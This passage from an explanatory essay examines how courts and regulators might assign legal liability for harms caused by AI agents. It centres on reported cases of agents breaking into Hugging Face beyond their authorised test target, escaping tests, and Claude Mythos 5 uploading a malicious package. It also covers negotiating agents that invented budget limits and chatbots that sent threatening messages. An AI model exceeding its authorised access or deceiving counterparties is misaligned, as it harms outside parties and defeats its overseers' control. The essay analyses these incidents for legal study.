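| Legal personhood | The model | The model's |
| Attribution | The company or user behind the model | Sometimes the model's |
| Objective standards | The company or user | Nobody's, since the court looks at conduct |
| Negligence and product liability | Mainly the developer | Nobody's, though the court may compare the model's conduct with a deliberate wrong |
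| Crimes of purpose or knowledge | A person or company | The defendant's |

The routes overlap, and most belong to civil law, where courts award compensation or order somebody to stop. Negligence is the main example of an objective standard. Criminal courts impose punishment and usually require mens rea, a guilty state of mind.

### The model as a legal person

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. Its answer, that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards, was wrong. When he took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada denied liability for the chatbot's answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable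 submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars.

The tribunal did not need to ask whether the chatbot understood its answer, because a misprinted page of fares would have led to the same result.

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute, as Idaho did in 2022 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient and make their owners or users answer for the harm they cause.

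The law can treat something without a mind as a person, as it does with companies. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons". Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), point out that the law of several US states already lets an AI system run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. In that case the company is the legal person, and someone the system harmed could recover only what the company owned.

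Gabriel Hallevy proposed in 2010 that AI systems could themselves be criminally liable. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch examined the idea in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), focusing on crimes by AI for which no human is to blame. They argued that punishing AI would not be incoherent, since the law already punishes companies, and that it might have some benefits. But they concluded that modest changes to the law governing people would work better.

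Gervais and Nay reject punishment and personhood for AI systems. They argue that nobody can punish, deter or shame an AI system, and that any cost imposed on it would fall on its developer or deployer. The experiment on o3 and its grader casts some doubt on the claim about deterrence, but the point about cost is stronger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face owned nothing, and their runs had ended before anyone could have sued them. Proof that they had real intentions would not have helped Hugging Face recover any money.

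### Attributing the conduct to a company

Judges decide whether someone agreed to a contract by how their words and actions reasonably appeared to the other side, not by what they privately intended. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the owner of a Virginia farm had signed a paper selling it and later said that he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously.

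Gervais and Nay argue that lawyers use intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, so the useful question is whether to treat a system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. On this view, it hardly matters if a model's aims derive from people, as Searle thought, because a company's intentions do too. US statutes on electronic commerce already recognise contracts made by "electronic agents" even when no human has reviewed the deal. The company supplies the necessary intention by deploying the system.

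Gervais and Nay ran 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence to see how far agents go beyond their instructions. One agent was told to keep the cost down and the other to maximise revenue. Every session ended in agreement, and the agents consistently misrepresented their positions, for example by inventing budget limits, though nobody had told them to. An AI coding agent ran the experiment and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering, so the findings need checking, but the legal argument does not depend on them. A company that gives a human negotiator broad authority is generally bound by the deals he makes and answers for the lies he tells in making them.

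The law is less clear when a system malfunctions. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan imagines a customer-service model that mistakenly makes an offer that a customer accepts and relies on. He thinks neither contract nor agency law seems to bind the business. Gervais and Nay would probably disagree, because the business presented the model as able to deal with customers.

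Outside contract, vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If courts extended it to AI agents, the agent's state of mind could matter in two ways.

The agent must have committed a wrong, or tort, and some torts require intention. Deceit, for example, requires the speaker to know that a statement is false or not to care whether it is true. The wrong must also fall within the scope of the job. Under a widely used American summary of the law, an independent course of conduct falls outside that scope if the employee did not intend it to serve any purpose of the employer. A delivery driver who speeds to arrive on time is acting within his job, but one who stops to rob a bank is not. Most of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to do well on a test that OpenAI had set them, which makes them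 more like the speeding driver.

This reasoning assumes that the agents had purposes. Anyone who thinks they only mimicked people with purposes must conclude that they committed no intentional wrong and served nobody's ends, so there was nothing to attribute to OpenAI. The dispute about mimicry could therefore change the legal result. Ramakrishnan thinks the doubt about the agents' purposes is unfounded. He argues that an agent that can pursue ends in service of its goals can have an intention "in the relevant sense", whether or not it is conscious. An interpretationist would agree, and a court could adopt the same standard without deciding whether interpretationism is true.

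Ramakrishnan opposes vicarious liability for other reasons. Suppose a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If the model made this up, a court might call it negligent and hold its developer liable. If it found the answer in a faulty database that the developer had supplied, the model may have behaved reasonably, in which case the developer would escape vicarious liability. Yet the developer may be just as much at fault for supplying the database.

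### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

A lawsuit in California is testing whether a company is legally responsible for what its AI agents do. On 29 September 2026 a legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Its central claim is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants the court to stop the agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Hugging Face did not bring the case. Its head, Clément Delangue, wanted a way to hold companies accountable but said at the end of July that he was not taking legal action at that time (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026, *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?*).

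The complaint described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. It also relies on a statute, in force since 1 January 2026, that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

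The new statute removes an excuse, but the claimants must still prove that someone acted knowingly. One way they could try is to attribute the agents' knowledge to OpenAI, citing notes such as the one acknowledging that the user had authorised only the target server. OpenAI could reply that a language model knows nothing, and the court would then have to decide whether models only mimic human expression, or at least what counts as knowledge under this law.

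Alternatively, the claimants could rely on what OpenAI's staff knew. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports their argument that the company knew hundreds of its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. This argument avoids any question about the agents' minds, but the claimants would still have to persuade the court that this general knowledge was enough, even if OpenAI did not know the agents would enter Hugging Face.

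### Standards that do not depend on intention

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the sceptical view that AI programs have no intentions, but hold that they still create risks for people. The law can either ascribe intentions to entities without them, as it does with companies, or apply an objective standard, usually that of a reasonable person. Ayres and Balkin favour applying objective standards to the people and companies that design and use AI. They also argue that using an AI agent in place of a human one should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

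Their conclusion holds even if their premise is wrong. Employers have to choose and supervise their staff carefully partly because people can intend harm. If models can too, developers have at least as much reason to be careful.

The agent case shows how the rule about substitution would work. Suppose OpenAI had hired 1,200 human hackers to attack practice targets, discovered that some were getting out onto the internet, and let them continue after partial repairs. A court would ask whether a reasonable company would have done that. It should ask the same question about OpenAI's handling of the agents, and the answer does not depend on whether the agents meant what they wrote.

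An objective standard does not always favour the victim. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary falsely described the suit as accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, but in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the summary as fact, given OpenAI's warnings about errors and the signs of error in the conversation. The journalist had soon realised that it was false, and he never published it. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless or that Walters had suffered any loss.

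Walters was a public figure, so he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The court considered what people at OpenAI knew, and none of them had known about the statement. If the court had counted the model's internal states as knowledge, Walters could have tried to show that ChatGPT represented the statement as false while making it, though he would still have lost on the other grounds.

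*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes another approach that does not rely on intention, proposed by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard. They took it from medieval English law on dogs and wild animals, and it classifies AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them.

| | Somebody is accountable | Nobody clearly is |
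|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian, such as a city's advice chatbot | Fox, such as a freely copied model that gives bad coding advice |
| High risk | Pit bull, such as a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf, such as a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

The attack on Hugging Face, which Farrar presents as one version of the wolf, was closer to an escaped pit bull by the scheme's criteria. The agents were dangerous, but OpenAI owned them, ran them on its own computers and could have switched them off. The scheme is more useful for systems that nobody runs, because there is no owner to sue, careful or not.

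### Negligence and the talking parrot

To win a negligence claim, a person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused a kind of damage that the law recognises. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence should be the main form of civil liability for the most capable models because it is flexible enough to cover their many uses, though he identifies gaps in it.

In one example, a famous stock trader also trains parrots, and one escapes and starts to say seemingly clever things about the markets. A stranger buys shares because of what it says and loses money. Ramakrishnan says that the stranger plainly has no claim against the trader, even if he was careless and could have foreseen the loss. American negligence law generally gives no compensation for purely financial loss unless the two sides had some special relationship.

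If a developer carelessly releases a model that defrauds a stranger to keep its user's business profitable, the ordinary rules of negligence treat the case like the parrot's, although the two seem very different. Ramakrishnan calls such gaps "remedial black holes". The same problem arises with emotional distress, which negligence law covers only in narrow circumstances. Seth Lazar and Vidhay Reddy would therefore have had difficulty suing over the messages from Bing and Gemini, however frightening they were. Nobody would have a claim over the warlord's threat, because the villagers it frightened were fictional.

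Ramakrishnan proposes that developers should have to take reasonable care not to release agents whose conduct would be an intentional tort or a crime if a comparable human did the same. His reasons include that developers have publicly promised governments to guard against such conduct, and that they create both the agent and its tendency to misbehave. He also cites a 2023 decision of New York's highest court, which allowed a claim against an investment bank for negligently supervising an employee who defrauded outsiders. He does not propose a general duty to avoid causing financial loss, which would be too broad because it might make a coding teacher liable for a pupil's later frauds.

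One of Ramakrishnan's examples closely resembles the break-in at Hugging Face. A model repeatedly gets into a company's online database without damaging anything, and the company spends a lot of money working out what happened and protecting itself. He thinks that ordinary tort law gives the company no remedy. A court that wanted to help would have to create a new duty based on the federal hacking statute.

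### Getting a claim to a jury

The other gap is in evidence. An American judge can end a case before trial if the claimant has no evidence for something she must prove, such as that the developer was careless. Most of the experts who could provide that evidence have worked for the leading AI companies or depend on them for access to models.

Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a rule for malfunctions. If a model's conduct was closely analogous to a serious intentional wrong, that alone should be enough to let the jury decide whether the developer was negligent. Courts already allow similar inferences. When a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, for instance, the jury may infer carelessness without being told exactly how it happened. The developer could still win by showing it had been careful.

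The rule would be easy to apply to the agents at Hugging Face, because a person who wrote that he was authorised to attack only one server and then broke into others would have committed a serious wrong. Hugging Face might not even need the rule, since OpenAI's own disclosures describe the earlier escapes and alerts. According to The Star's *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* (2026), legal experts think a company would clearly be responsible if, for example, its executives had understood the predicted risks of its models.

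Claude Mythos 5 is a harder case because it uploaded a malicious package after deciding that it was probably in a simulation. A person who sincerely believed this would not have knowingly attacked anyone, so the act would not be comparable to a deliberate wrong unless the court thought the person was reckless or did not really believe it. To compare a model's conduct with a human wrong, a court therefore has to know how the model interpreted its situation. It can work this out from the model's notes, actions and reruns without deciding whether the model's apparent beliefs are real or imitated.

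Ramakrishnan also mentions defining a malfunction as conduct that violates clear expectations of safety. Mythos 5's conduct would meet that definition whatever the model believed, because nobody expects a security test to put malware in a public software repository.

### Defective products and strict liability

Manufacturers can be liable for a defective product even if nobody proves they were careless. American courts have traditionally treated software as information or a service, not as a product, but that is beginning to change. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbots heavily. A federal court in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design. The companies settled that case and four related ones in January 2026, so no appeal court ruled on the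 question. In the European Union, a revised product liability directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

Product liability does not require examining the model's mind, but it fits the agent case poorly because it covers products that businesses sell or distribute, and nearly all the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased model. Ramakrishnan gives the example of models that escape from their developer's own tests, which negligence covers and product liability does not.

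Hawthorne points out in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders, a careful company may owe the victims nothing under negligence law. Strict liability would make the company pay anyway, as keepers of tigers generally must when the animals hurt somebody. Ramakrishnan replies that models bring large benefits to people who never pay the developer, for example by finding security flaws before criminals do. A developer that had to pay for all the harm but received only part of the benefit might not make such abilities available.

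Neither rule works well for very large harms. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent such a disaster.

### Crimes that need purpose or knowledge

Criminal liability is fairly easy to assign when somebody tells an agent to break into a company. A burglar who sends a trained monkey through a window is guilty of burglary, and the monkey's intent is irrelevant. Liability is harder to assign in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents chose the target and no human wanted them to.

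The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access computers without authorisation. One of its offences covers damage caused recklessly, but the access must still have been intentional. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official whom Tucker interviewed, sees no sign that the companies told their agents to enter anyone's network. He thinks an agent's intention will be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". The agents' notes seem to show knowledge, and OpenAI controlled the agents, but no human at OpenAI is known to have had both the knowledge and the intention the offence requires.

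The law on helping criminals does not fill the gap. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that aiding a crime requires acting with the purpose of helping it succeed, and that knowing about it is generally not enough. US prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings, then dropped the case during the trial. They were more successful against executives of Backpage, a website whose staff had edited advertisements for prostitution and coached advertisers on getting around its rules. A developer that offers a general-purpose model to everyone is more like FedEx than Backpage.

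Courts could close the gap by treating agents like employees. A US company can be guilty of a crime because of what an employee did and knew while working for it, and some courts have combined the knowledge of several employees. If agents' knowledge counted in the same way, their notes might help convict OpenAI. A conviction could then depend on whether an agent can know something or only mimics the writing of someone who does.

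Gervais and Nay oppose this step. They would readily treat an agent's conduct as intentional in a contract dispute, but they think criminal punishment requires someone who can bear moral blame. They would look instead at whether people were reckless in deploying the system. In another of their experiments, an agent had to build server software while files went missing and permissions failed. In 50 trials, it sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. They argue that as such evidence accumulates, developers will find it harder to say they did not know how persistent their agents were. A developer that deliberately avoids testing may count as knowing what the tests would have shown.

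Their claim that legal intent was never simply about inner states goes too far in criminal law. They cite *Morissette v. United States* (1952) to show that juries infer intent from circumstances. Morissette, a scrap dealer, had taken used bomb casings from a military range and said he thought they were abandoned. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury consider whether he believed that. Although juries have to infer what a defendant believed, the verdict can still depend on that belief.

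### Recklessness and its limits

A prosecutor who relies on recklessness has to show that people at the company knew of the risk. Just Security describes three cases that suggest how much knowledge is required.

Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. Prosecutors said executives knew the design was dangerous, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver and found no basis for charging the company. But in California, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after her two dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had been involved in about 30 earlier incidents, and people had told her to muzzle them. The state's Supreme Court later explained that murder required her to be aware she was endangering human life, but not that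 death was highly probable.

The case against OpenAI's staff would resemble Knoller's in that they too had been warned. But nobody died at Hugging Face, and the warnings were about agents reaching the internet and taking control of internal systems, not about attacks on other companies. Prosecutors would also need an offence that covers reckless testing. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that does this. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested a narrower approach of pursuing people who create models to commit crimes, which would exclude the attack on Hugging Face.

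Gervais and Nay suggest that legislatures could create endangerment offences for deploying dangerous systems without adequate controls, just as reckless driving is a crime even if nobody is hurt. The agent's intentions would be irrelevant to such an offence, and prosecutors would not have to wait for an attack.

Threats raise the same difficulty as break-ins. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the state can punish someone for a threat only if he was at least reckless about whether others would find his words threatening. Bing's message to Lazar would easily qualify as threatening if a person had sent it. But no person chose the words, and Microsoft's staff did not know about them in advance. Unless a court found that Bing itself had disregarded the risk of frightening him, no one would be guilty of making the threat.

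### What regulators can do

Regulators can act against a company without proving that its AI agents intended harm. Florida's attorney general began an action against OpenAI in June 2026, and the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission has said that agents are not independent actors.

In October the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' break-ins, after finding the documents they had already volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December or January, but on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is more, for breaking the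 rules intentionally or negligently, but the intention or negligence has to be the company's.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence that doesn't depend on the agents' minds, because the Act exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers such failures.

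Two American states compare models' conduct with human crimes in their rules for the largest developers. California requires these developers to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. New York's law similarly covers conduct by a model that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human committed it. Developers can plan for such conduct whether or not they think a model can have a guilty mind.

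Rules of this kind would also make outsiders less dependent on developers for evidence, a problem that lawsuits may make worse. Most of what outsiders know about the agents' notes and the earlier alerts comes from OpenAI's disclosures or from investigators it let in. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of paying damages discourages developers from looking for such evidence and publishing it. He therefore wants independent bodies with the legal power to check how developers investigate risks before anyone is harmed. Without them, a court that did need to know what an agent understood might have to rely on whatever records the defendant had chosen to keep.
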